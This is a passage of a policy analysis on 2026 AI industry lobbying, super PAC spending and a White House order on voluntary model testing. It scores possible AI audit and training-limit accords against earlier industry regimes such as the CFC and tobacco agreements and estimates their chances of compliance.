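OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of the year, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, both from a low base. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, roughly $6.5 million and $5 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times.

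*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent a total of about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. The companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, but it is unclear how these would produce a difference of $1.7 million.

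Lobbying disclosures list the subjects a company lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each or what it asked for. Nvidia's subjects included 6G networks and quantum computing as well as export controls, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). OpenAI's included safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information. Anthropic lobbied on export controls and on a bill that would make data-centre developers pay the electricity costs they cause.

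Election spending is much larger, and most of it comes from two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The amounts below are CNBC's calculations up to 20 October, as given in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

| | Leading the Future | Groups that want stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
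| Prominent backers | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Aim | Faster AI development under uniform national rules | Stricter safety rules, with freedom for states to make their own |
| Spent on primaries | $26 million | $32.1 million |
| Spent on general elections | $8 million | $6.9 million |

These figures contradict the claim by the head of Alliance for Secure AI Action, quoted by POGO, that "all of the money" is on the side of no regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave money to a nonprofit linked to Public First, the main network on the safeguards side, on condition that it not be used for elections. Such gifts can still free other donors' money for campaigning. Amodei himself gave $1 million.

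The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where one of the candidates was Alex Bores, who wrote a state AI safety law. A Leading the Future committee spent $8.3 million against him, and a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, 35 per cent to 39. His defeat is hard to attribute to Leading the Future's spending, since his supporters spent nearly twice as much, but the attack may have discouraged other politicians from proposing similar laws.

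The banks' trade associations advertised against a particular capital rule, but AI super PACs often campaigned on subjects other than AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting the MAGA movement and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". These advertisements would make sense if the super PACs wanted to win the gratitude of future lawmakers rather than to change voters' minds about AI.

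By Sledge's count in late October, only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. He suggests that they had noticed the public's hostility to AI, while Leading the Future says that money achieves more in primaries. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost in November, and that Brockman had withdrawn a further $25 million donation in September. On the other side, several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost, but it did better with Democrats, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

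### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model proved unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and the White House drafted an executive order on testing such models before release. The draft asked developers to voluntarily give the government early access for up to 90 days. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports a minimum of 90 days, but other accounts give 90 as the maximum. The draft also stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised compulsory licences.

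The White House showed the draft to companies on 19 May and invited several chief executives to a signing ceremony two days later. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Most of what is known about the companies' role comes from unnamed sources.

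| Who | Reported position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, investor and former White House AI adviser | Against; feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing | Unnamed officials say that he telephoned Trump that morning |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Against | Unnamed sources; Meta did not comment |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Against | Unnamed sources; Musk denies it |
| OpenAI | For | An unnamed source, and earlier signs of support |
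| Anthropic | For voluntary vetting | Earlier signs of support |
| Some industry officials, unnamed | Wanted 14 days instead of 90 | An account by a lobbying firm |

Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor credits the three with persuading the White House to stop the order, which it says OpenAI supported. According to PYMNTS, Musk replied that he did not know what was in the order and that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign it. Fortune (2026) says Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for voluntary vetting. One of Axios' sources says Trump "just hates regulation", so Sacks may not have needed to persuade him much.

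There were also practical reasons to shorten the review. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would be testing about six models at any time with 90-day reviews, or two with 30-day reviews. They doubt that the testing centre has enough staff for the longer reviews, though they think the order's benefits justified its drawbacks.

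Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), keeps the statement about licences and allows the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The public release may be later still. But the scheme is voluntary and 30 days is the maximum, so a developer could offer a week or nothing.

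The lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), finds only one other notable change, a larger role for the commerce secretary. One of the firm's directors calls the order a minor win for the technology industry but thinks Sacks lost overall, because Trump signed nearly the same document. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that Politico saw the order as a victory for the industry. BGR's reading seems closer to the text. The delay and the shorter limit suggest that objections had some effect, but nobody has published evidence that a particular company's request led to the 30-day limit.

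The order gave agencies 60 days to design the review framework, and they finished it by the beginning of August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or say who had seen it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In a letter to Trump released by ARI (2026), 28 organisations, including progressive and free-market groups, warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench their models. Secrecy about tests for cyberattacks can be justified, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether companies influenced the rules after the order was signed.

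### The split among developers

Nearly everyone in this dispute says they want national rules. Leading the Future wants rules that would replace the states' different laws and let developers move faster. Amodei wants a legal mandate that binds every frontier developer, and has called for a slower pace of development. A company's support for "federal regulation" therefore means little until the company says what the regulation should require and whether states could go further.

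Anthropic would gain from such a mandate because its competitors would have to spend heavily on safety testing, as it already does. OpenAI's position is less clear. It supported the June order and, according to Semafor, has pressed for regulation in the states, but its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the network that opposes differing state laws. Brockman also signed the White House Accord for OpenAI. His donations are personal, but a legislator could reasonably wonder which position the company would defend in a close vote.

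Meta has more reason to oppose a release delay than its stake ratio suggests. It is trying to catch up with the leading developers, and a rule that slowed everyone equally would make that harder. Nvidia sells to nearly all of them, so it would lose orders under any general limit on training. Andreessen Horowitz invests in young companies, which have to spend a larger share of their sales on lawyers and auditors.

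### Concern about risk or an advantage over rivals?

In October 2025 Sacks called Anthropic's safety advocacy "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to the law firm Jones Walker. He meant that Anthropic was using public fear to obtain rules that would hurt its competitors. Such a strategy could work, since a $5 million audit would cost a company with $10 billion in sales 0.05 per cent of its revenue, but would cost one with $50 million in sales 10 per cent.

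The simple version of this charge, that such rules burden start-ups, is a poor fit for rules with a size threshold. California's law on safety frameworks applies to large developers, so it puts little burden on start-ups. A large company could still benefit if the rule raised the costs of an equally large competitor that had spent less on safety. Sacks is an investor, and his interest in lighter rules is no less commercial than Anthropic's interest in stricter ones.

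Both motives can be present, as they probably were at DuPont, and public statements are not enough to tell them apart. A costly step taken before competitors do the same is better evidence of real concern. Anthropic voluntarily limited the release of Mythos, which presumably cost it sales. But the restriction also made the model famous, and it was not entirely Anthropic's choice. According to Jones Walker, the administration on 30 April blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic also refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, which led to a public dispute with a large customer.

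Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause shows that it would not make the largest sacrifice alone, but it fits either motive. The companies' positions on the June order are more informative. The proposed review covered models with advanced cyber capabilities, which Anthropic and OpenAI had already developed, so they were supporting a scheme that would probably affect them first. Companies trying to burden smaller rivals would be unlikely to do that. But the scheme was voluntary and could give them a valuable early relationship with the government. A stronger test would be whether a company supported a compulsory delay for any model above a danger threshold that only it had reached. Commercial advantage would be a poor explanation for that support.

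## Scoring the AI industry against the earlier regimes

An AI accord could resemble the agreement on CFCs or the one on cigarettes, depending on what it requires of companies. The comparison below covers two possible accords. An audit accord, much like the White House Accord, would require each developer to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and fix the problems found. A limit accord would cap the training of frontier models or keep the most dangerous ones off the market.

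Each accord and each earlier agreement gets a score from 0 to 2 on each of eight features. The scores are the author's judgement, and another person could reasonably set many of them a point higher or lower.

### The eight features

A higher score means a condition that should make companies more likely to comply.

| Feature | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Hundreds of firms or more | Herfindahl index of 1,000–1,800, or a few dozen main firms | Index above 1,800, or up to ten main firms |
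| Low stake ratio | Over half of revenue at stake | 10–50%, or a noticeable cost on most sales | Under 10%, or a trivial cost |
| Profitable substitute | None | Available, but less profitable or often banned | At least as profitable |
| Threat of stricter domestic law | No serious threat | Possible, or only in some places | Firms expect it soon |
| Independent measurement | Firms produce the figures and outsiders can seldom check them | Outsiders check part of the evidence | Outsiders inspect for themselves |
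| Leverage over non-parties | None | Partial, or not tied to joining | Outsiders lose a market or a service they need |
| No state ownership or military value | A great deal of either | Some | Little |
| Slow change in the product | Leading products last about a year | They last a few years | Much the same after ten years |

Concentration is the most debatable feature, since it also helps an industry lobby. It gets a high score here because the question is whether firms comply once a rule exists. The stake ratio and the substitute overlap, since a firm with a good substitute has less to lose.

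### Scores for seven earlier agreements

The tanker column covers only the equipment rule. The two pacts among firms are INPO, in the reactor operators column, and Responsible Care before outside certification, in the chemical makers column.

| Feature | CFC makers | Tanker owners | Nuclear exporters | Cigarette makers | Banks | Reactor operators | Chemical makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
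| Concentration | 2: four US producers | 0: thousands of ships | 1: few reactor makers, many parts makers | 2: one firm makes over 40% | 1: a few dozen large banks | 1: a few dozen utilities | 0: thousands of plants |
| Low stake ratio | 2: 2% at DuPont | 1: $5 million a ship | 2: small for large firms like Siemens | 0: nearly all revenue | 1: lending needs more capital | 1: safety work at every plant | 1: cleaner plants cost money |
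| Substitute | 2: new chemicals at higher prices | 1: same cargo, higher cost | 1: reactors without fuel technology | 1: vapes, often banned | 1: more capital, lower returns | 2: reliable plants sell more power | 1: cleaner processes, uneven savings |
| Threat of law | 2: EPA limits | 2: American double-hull proposal | 1: varied by country | 1: strict in some countries | 1: strong in the 1980s, weaker later | 2: NRC could close plants | 1: fear of new laws after Bhopal |
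| Measurement | 1: firms' figures, with checks | 2: surveyors and ports | 1: inspections in the buyer's country | 1: visible packs, but industry tracking data | 0: banks' own models | 2: visiting engineers and NRC | 0: self-grading |
| Leverage | 2: trade bans | 2: ports detain ships | 1: can refuse buyers, not stop other sellers | 0: none | 2: access to New York and London | 2: insurer requires membership | 0: firms could stay out |
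| No state or military interest | 2: mostly private | 2: mostly private | 0: weapons | 0: Chinese state monopoly | 1: some state-owned banks | 2: mostly private | 2: private |
| Slow change | 2: same CFCs for decades | 2: ships last decades | 2: so do reactor designs | 2: cigarettes change little | 1: new financial products | 2: plants run for decades | 2: plants run for decades |
| **Total** | **15** | **12** | **9** | **7** | **8** | **14** | **7** |

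The next table scores the formal step and the costly duty separately. "Partly" means the duty applied in some places or on paper, with large exceptions.

| Case | Was the formal step taken? | Did the costly duty hold for ten years? |
|---|---|---|
| CFC makers | Yes, national quotas | Yes, they ended production |
| Tanker owners | Yes, surveys and certificates | Yes, they fitted the equipment |
| Nuclear exporters | Yes, guidelines and licences | Partly, some sensitive sales continued |
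| Cigarette makers | Yes, nearly every state joined | Partly, many countries left taxes low or allowed advertising |
| Banks | Yes, national capital rules | Partly, many held less capital than their real risks required |
| Reactor operators | Yes, all joined | Yes, most acted on inspectors' criticism |
| Chemical makers | Yes, they adopted the codes | No, pollution did not fall faster |

The CFC makers earn the clearest "yes". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Deep-Sixing CFCs*, American production fell 62 per cent between the Montreal Protocol and 1994, before the ban took effect. The duty was also expensive. The EPA estimated that removing CFCs from the country would cost $45 billion up to 2075, though it expected far larger savings in health and crops. The "yes" for reactor operators is less certain, because Peach Bottom's owner ignored INPO until the NRC closed the plant.

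All seven cases are marked "yes" for the formal step, so the scores cannot explain why companies or governments take that step. The table also leaves out negotiations that collapsed.

For the costly duty, the three cases coded "yes" have the three highest totals. If the scores were unrelated to the outcomes, this would happen by chance one time in 35. But the author knew how each case had ended before scoring it, and knowing that a case succeeded makes it hard not to see favourable conditions in it. The pattern is therefore much weaker evidence than a one-in-35 result would normally be.

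### How concentrated is the AI industry?

The number of companies that develop language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*. Far fewer were near the frontier. Eight offered the best available performance for at least one price level, up from two about three years earlier.

Developers need computing power to train models, so how it is divided among them gives a useful estimate of the industry's concentration. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five largest American developers used in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

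| Developer | H100 equivalents | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| **Total** | **6,127,000** | **100%** | **About 2,220** |

An index of 2,220 is above the American threshold of 1,800, but the calculation leaves out every Chinese developer. If four more companies each had 5 per cent of the enlarged total, the index would fall to about 1,520. It would fall much further if the market included everyone who uses AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these five developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

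Revenue is more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic took 89 per cent of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. Even if they split that share equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be at least 3,960 (2 × 44.5²). This figure leaves out Google and Meta, which are not start-ups, so it overstates the concentration of the whole industry.

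Surveys of business customers differ on who leads. According to The Decoder, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that large companies expected to spend 53 per cent of their 2026 model budgets on OpenAI and 18 per cent each on Anthropic and Google, which gives an index of at least 3,457. Aigazine reports a survey of American executives that put Anthropic first in 2025 with 40 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 27, Google with 21 and Meta with 8, for an index of about 2,830. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, so its ranking warrants caution, but the market is concentrated in both surveys.

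Figures based on use are lower. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) calculates that the index for running language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent. It calls the market "moderately concentrated", which fits the old American threshold of 2,500 but not the present one. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds an index of only about 1,150 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many developers' models. Its users probably switch between models more than most people do, so this figure may be too low for the industry. Counting the frontier models each developer released in 2025 gives about 490, but that gives a little-used model the same weight as a popular one.

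Most of the figures based on money or computing power exceed 1,800, so AI gets a 2 for concentration. A 1 would also be defensible, especially for an agreement that included Chinese developers. Concentration may increase. Korinek and Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the high fixed costs of training favour large developers, despite fierce competition between them.

The leading firms can also change places quickly. In 2025 OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. By August 2026 Anthropic's sales were reportedly running at $65 billion a year and OpenAI's at over $40 billion (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). Anthropic's annual rate had reached $81 billion by November, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan,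 2026). DuPont, by contrast, was the largest CFC maker from the first warnings in the 1970s until the phase-out.

AI developers' suppliers are much more concentrated than the developers. Akimitsu finds that the concentration index for advanced chip packaging is about 8,100, because TSMC of Taiwan does 90 per cent of it. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the index for those machines is 10,000. Nvidia supplies about 86 per cent of AI processors, which gives an index of at least 7,400. According to the OECD, it had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors in 2023. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts supply relationships instead of sales and also finds the most concentration in hardware.

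These suppliers are a source of leverage because a developer that loses access to their products has few alternatives. They do not raise the concentration score, which measures concentration among the companies an accord would bind. If governments sign the accord, the number of countries also matters. Chinese organisations released 48 per cent of the frontier models that Akimitsu counts for 2025, and American organisations released 41 per cent, so an agreement between the two governments could cover nearly 90 per cent of them.

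### Scores for two AI accords

| Feature | Audit accord | Limit accord |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 2: most measures above 1,800 | 2: same firms |
| Low stake ratio | 2: audits are cheap | 0: nearly all revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Substitute | 2: same models stay on sale | 1: current models stay on sale, but growth suffers |
| Threat of law | 1: some laws, more possible | 0: no major government plans a stricter limit |
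| Measurement | 1: auditors whom the developer hires | 1: releases are visible, training mostly is not |
| Leverage | 1: chips, but not tied to joining | 1: same |
| No state or military interest | 0: strong military interest | 0: same |
| Slow change | 0: leads last a few months | 0: same |
| **Total** | **9** | **5** |

The **stake ratio** score is based on OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with the most to lose, because a limit would achieve little if either ignored it.

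**Substitute.** The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together spend over $30 billion a year more than they earn, mostly on training. If a limit bound all their competitors too, they could keep selling current models and save some of that money. But PYMNTS reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to infrastructure and aims for revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. It would struggle to pay for those commitments without better models.

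**Threat of law.** Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Washington is keeping to self-regulation. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the Accord legal force, and California is already suing OpenAI. These pressures make compulsory audits more likely, but none of them would impose a general limit on training. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a campaign, Team Human, that wants an international agreement to slow AI down, whereas DuPont faced an agency with the power to restrict CFCs.

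**Measurement.** Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but they know much less about training. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for Google DeepMind's computing power runs from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, which is too wide to prove that DeepMind had exceeded a cap by half. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so chip owners could help by reporting how much each customer uses. According to Epoch AI, five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Google and Meta, however, would be reporting partly on themselves.

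**Pace.** The OECD finds that a developer stays at the frontier of price and performance for only a few months, and that the number of language models on sale rose from 22 to 453 between January 2024 and April 2026. A safety test can become outdated before the next annual audit.

### Which earlier case is nearest?

The distance between two cases is the sum of the differences between their scores:

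distance = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a₈ − b₈|

The distance runs from 0 for identical scores to 16 for opposite ones. For example, the audit accord differs from the nuclear exporters by one point on concentration, one on the substitute and two on the pace of change, so the distance is 4.

| Earlier case | Distance from the audit accord | Distance from the limit accord |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exporters | **4** | 6 |
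| CFC makers | 6 | 10 |
| Cigarette makers | 6 | **4** |
| Banks | 7 | 7 |
| Reactor operators | 9 | 11 |
| Chemical makers | 10 | 10 |
| Tanker owners | 11 | 11 |

The audit accord is closest to the nuclear suppliers' guidelines, and the limit accord is closest to the tobacco convention. In both earlier cases, compliance with the costly duty was only partial. A distance of 4 is not especially small, since the average distance between two of the earlier cases is about 6 and each is within 5 of at least one other.

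One can check the method by hiding each earlier regime's outcome in turn and predicting it from the most similar remaining case. The prediction is right for five of the seven. Banks are a tie, because they are equally similar to the nuclear exporters, which had the same outcome, and the chemical makers, which did not. The prediction is wrong for the chemical makers, which most resemble tanker owners and banks. Their programme, Responsible Care, shared several favourable conditions with the tanker rule but lacked independent measurement and any leverage over firms outside it. Those two conditions probably mattered more than the method allows, since it weights all conditions equally.

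The tobacco and AI industries also differ in a way that the scores do not capture. No large cigarette company asked governments to slow the industry down, whereas Anthropic's chief executive has asked for a slower pace of AI development. If he and his competitors sincerely want that, an accord limiting AI development would have supporters that the tobacco convention lacked. The tobacco comparison would still hold for what the AI companies stand to lose.

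The nuclear comparison is also weaker because its score for military interest reflects governments that wanted to arm or befriend the buyer, while a government that values AI for its armed forces has much less reason to object to an audit of a commercial developer. If military interest were left out of the scoring, the CFC makers would be as close to the audit accord as the nuclear exporters.

### Changing the weights and the scores

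The last row shows a sceptic's scores, which differ by one point wherever an AI score is doubtful. Both accords get 1 instead of 2 for concentration, because of the Chinese developers, and 0 instead of 1 for measurement and leverage. The audit accord also gets 1 instead of 2 for its substitute, because fixing the problems an audit finds could delay a sale. The limit accord gets 1 instead of 0 for its stake ratio, because Google and Meta would lose less.

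| Test | Nearest to the audit accord | Nearest to the limit accord |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | Nuclear exporters | Cigarette makers |
| Double the weight of any one feature | Nuclear exporters | Cigarette makers |
| Leave out the stake ratio | Nuclear exporters and cigarette makers | Nuclear exporters and cigarette makers |
| Leave out state or military interest | Nuclear exporters and CFC makers | Cigarette makers |
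| Leave out any other single feature | Nuclear exporters | Cigarette makers |
| Square the differences | Nuclear exporters, then banks | Cigarette makers, then banks |
| Leave out the CFC makers | Nuclear exporters | Cigarette makers |
| Use the sceptic's scores | Nuclear exporters | Banks |

The stake ratio does most to separate the two accords. For the limit accord, cigarette makers stay nearer than nuclear exporters as long as

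weight of leverage < weight of concentration + 2 × weight of stake ratio

With equal weights this is 1 < 3, so the order would reverse only if leverage counted more than three times as much as each of the other features. The audit accord's nearest match is more sensitive to the weights. Doubling the weights of both concentration and the substitute would tie the CFC makers with the nuclear exporters.

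Squaring the differences makes one gap of two points count more than two gaps of one. Banks then come within a point of first place for both accords, mainly because their scores are nearly all 1. A case with middling scores is never very far from any other case, so a close match with the banks is less informative than a close match with the cigarette makers would be.

Leaving out the CFC makers does not change either nearest match, but it makes the audit accord's prospects look worse. The CFC makers are the only case within 8 points of that accord in which the costly duty held for ten years. Optimism about audits therefore depends heavily on one treaty, in which the largest producer expected to earn more from the substitute.

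The sceptic's scores change the results more. The limit accord's nearest match becomes the banks, with nuclear exporters, cigarette makers and chemical makers each one point further away. The audit accord keeps its nearest match, but its distance from the CFC makers grows from 6 to 10. Both nearest matches stay the same if any one of four doubtful scores for the earlier cases is changed: cigarette makers to 1 for state interest, nuclear exporters to 1 for stake ratio, banks to 1 for measurement, or CFC makers to 2 for measurement.

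Governments could also change some of the real conditions by threatening a stricter law, arranging independent measurement and offering chips only to developers that accepted the limit. If the limit accord then scored 2 on all three, its distance from the tanker rule and the reactor pact would fall from 11 to 7. Cigarette makers would still be slightly nearer, at 6, because the developers would still have most of their revenue at stake and their product would still be changing quickly and militarily valuable.

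### Which conclusions survive

Not every test supports the claim that a limit on frontier AI would be like tobacco control, but all of them support the more general claim that a limit accord is unlike the three cases where a costly duty held for ten years. With both the original scores and the sceptic's, it is at least 10 points from each of those cases, and its nearest neighbours are cases where the duty held partly or failed. In every test that includes the CFC treaty, the limit accord is further from the treaty than the audit accord is, so the treaty's success is a poor reason to expect developers to accept a limit.

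The audit accord still resembles the nuclear guidelines, although two of the tests produce a tie. This resemblance is better evidence of whether companies would fix expensive problems than of whether they would hire auditors, because companies or governments took the formal step in all seven earlier cases, including those that had little in common with AI.

Changing the scoring weights cannot correct for the pace of AI development. Six of the seven earlier agreements score 2 for slow change, the banking agreement scores 1, and both AI accords score 0. None of the seven therefore shows how companies behave when the product changes faster than inspectors can write tests for it. Banking comes closest, and banks' own risk models were wrong for years before researchers could prove it.

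## Forecasts for present and possible AI commitments

The seven earlier agreements can provide rough starting probabilities for an AI accord. The formal step followed in all seven (100 per cent), and the costly duty held for ten years in three (43 per cent). The first figure is plainly too high for a forecast, since seven successes do not make failure impossible.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a correction for small samples. If something has happened in k cases out of n, his rule gives the probability that it will happen in the next case as

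(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The rule assumes that, before anyone has seen a case, every success rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After k successes in n cases, each rate has a weight proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and the weighted average of p is (k + 1)/(n + 2). With no cases, the estimate is 1/2, and one success in one case raises it to 2/3.

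| Outcome | Record | Laplace's estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal step taken | 7 of 7 | 8/9 = 89% | 63% to over 99% |
| Costly duty held | 3 of 7 | 4/9 = 44% | 16% to 76% |

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the cases as independent. The United States was a leading force in several of them.

The 11 per cent chance that a formal step fails comes entirely from the imaginary failure added by the rule. A similar rule that adds only half a success and half a failure would give 94 per cent for the formal step's success and leave the costly duty at 44. The coding of outcomes matters much more than the choice of rule. Three costly duties held "partly", and the 44 per cent estimate counts them as failures. Counting them as half-successes would raise it to 61 per cent, and counting them as full successes would raise it to 78. The strict count suits AI better,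 since a safety duty with large exceptions might not cover the most dangerous model.

### A check against 53 treaties

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) covers a much wider range of treaties. Steven Hoffman also led the tobacco study that found no global effect on smoking. His team searched 24,096 records for quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries and found 224. Of these, 82 gave enough detail for a combined analysis, which covered 53 treaties.

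Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects that governments intended. The team found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaking them. Investors similarly gave chemical companies credit for Responsible Care.

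Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty design feature associated with better results. In the Nautilus interview *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier defines enforcement as the possibility of a specific sanction from a court, committee or other legal authority. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. That is discouraging for the White House Accord, which consists largely of oversight and has no sanction. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan for the study, lists the comparisons by policy field and by enforcement in advance, so they are less likely to be chance findings. However, the plan also counted public shaming as enforcement.

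Of the seven agreements, the three that succeeded had penalties that somebody was prepared to use. CFC makers faced trade bans, tanker owners faced detention in port, and reactor operators faced closure by the regulator. The four that did not succeed had no penalty of their own or, like Responsible Care, never used it. From these results, Laplace's rule puts the chance that a similar agreement succeeds at 80 per cent with such a penalty and 17 per cent without one. The division is not entirely clean, because national law could punish banks and nuclear exporters, both of which are in the second group.

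The review is an imperfect check on the 44 per cent estimate because it measures effectiveness rather than compliance. It also converts each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which shows how clearly an effect differs from zero but not how large it is. A study with nine times as many observations would typically have a Z-statistic three times as high for the same effect. And environmental treaties can do poorly on average even though one of them, the Montreal Protocol, was a great success. Still, the review suggests that 44 per cent is too high for a duty without a penalty.

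Timing is another reason for caution. Studies that measured from the signing of a treaty found the largest effects. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, effects were much smaller at ratification and absent once the treaty was in force. Hoffman infers that negotiation itself changes how governments behave. If the same is true of companies, the Accord may already have had much of its effect. The pattern could also arise because governments change their conduct before a treaty binds them, which leaves little change for studies that measure from a later stage to find.

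### Adjusting the starting estimate for AI

The adjustments below use odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A probability of 44 per cent is odds of about 4 to 5, or 0.80. Each step multiplies the odds by a factor, set by judgement, for one feature of the industry. Under the audit accord, the costly duty is to fix what auditors find. Under the limit accord, it is to stay within the cap.

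| Step | Audit accord | Limit accord |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 (44%) | 0.80 (44%) |
| Revenue at stake | × 1.5 = 1.20 (55%) | × 0.5 = 0.40 (29%) |
| Threat of stricter law | No change | × 0.5 = 0.20 (17%) |
| Penalties | × 0.5 = 0.60 (38%) | No change |
| Measurement | × 0.75 = 0.45 (31%) | × 0.75 = 0.15 (13%) |
| Military interest | No change | × 0.75 = 0.11 (10%) |
| Pace of change | × 0.75 = 0.34 (25%) | × 0.75 = 0.08 (8%) |

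Most audit findings would cost a developer far less than a limit on its main product, so the first step raises one estimate and lowers the other. Concentration has no separate step because it helps both lobbyists and inspectors.

The threat of a stricter federal law is weak. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The administration's AI task force has since warned companies that it will not tolerate late incident reports or inadequate corrections. But it discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. State laws and the chance that the Accord itself becomes law are enough to leave the audit estimate unchanged, but they do not make a limit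 more likely, as the Accord does not contain one.

The split between the seven cases would justify a larger reduction for the lack of penalties, since going from 44 to 17 per cent means dividing the odds by four. Halving the odds seems more reasonable, because consumer law can punish a company for lying about its audits. A binding limit would presumably have penalties of its own.

On measurement, AI scored about as well as the average earlier case, but that score may be too high. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that the Accord does not specify who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a developer's controls and then approve them, or accept a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai's firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the Accord does leave these points open.

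Even if every factor were exactly right, uncertainty in the starting estimate would leave a range of 7 to 57 per cent for the audit accord and 2 to 25 per cent for the limit accord.

### Objections to using these precedents

The seven cases are famous, so they probably overrepresent success. People remember the Montreal Protocol because it worked, and few write histories of minor agreements that companies ignored. If four obscure agreements were added to the sample, and the costly duty had failed in all of them, the record would be 3 of 11, and Laplace's rule would give 4/13, or 31 per cent. The same adjustments would then give 16 per cent for the audit accord and 4 per cent for the limit accord. This correction seems justified, since the broader review of treaties is also less encouraging than the seven cases.

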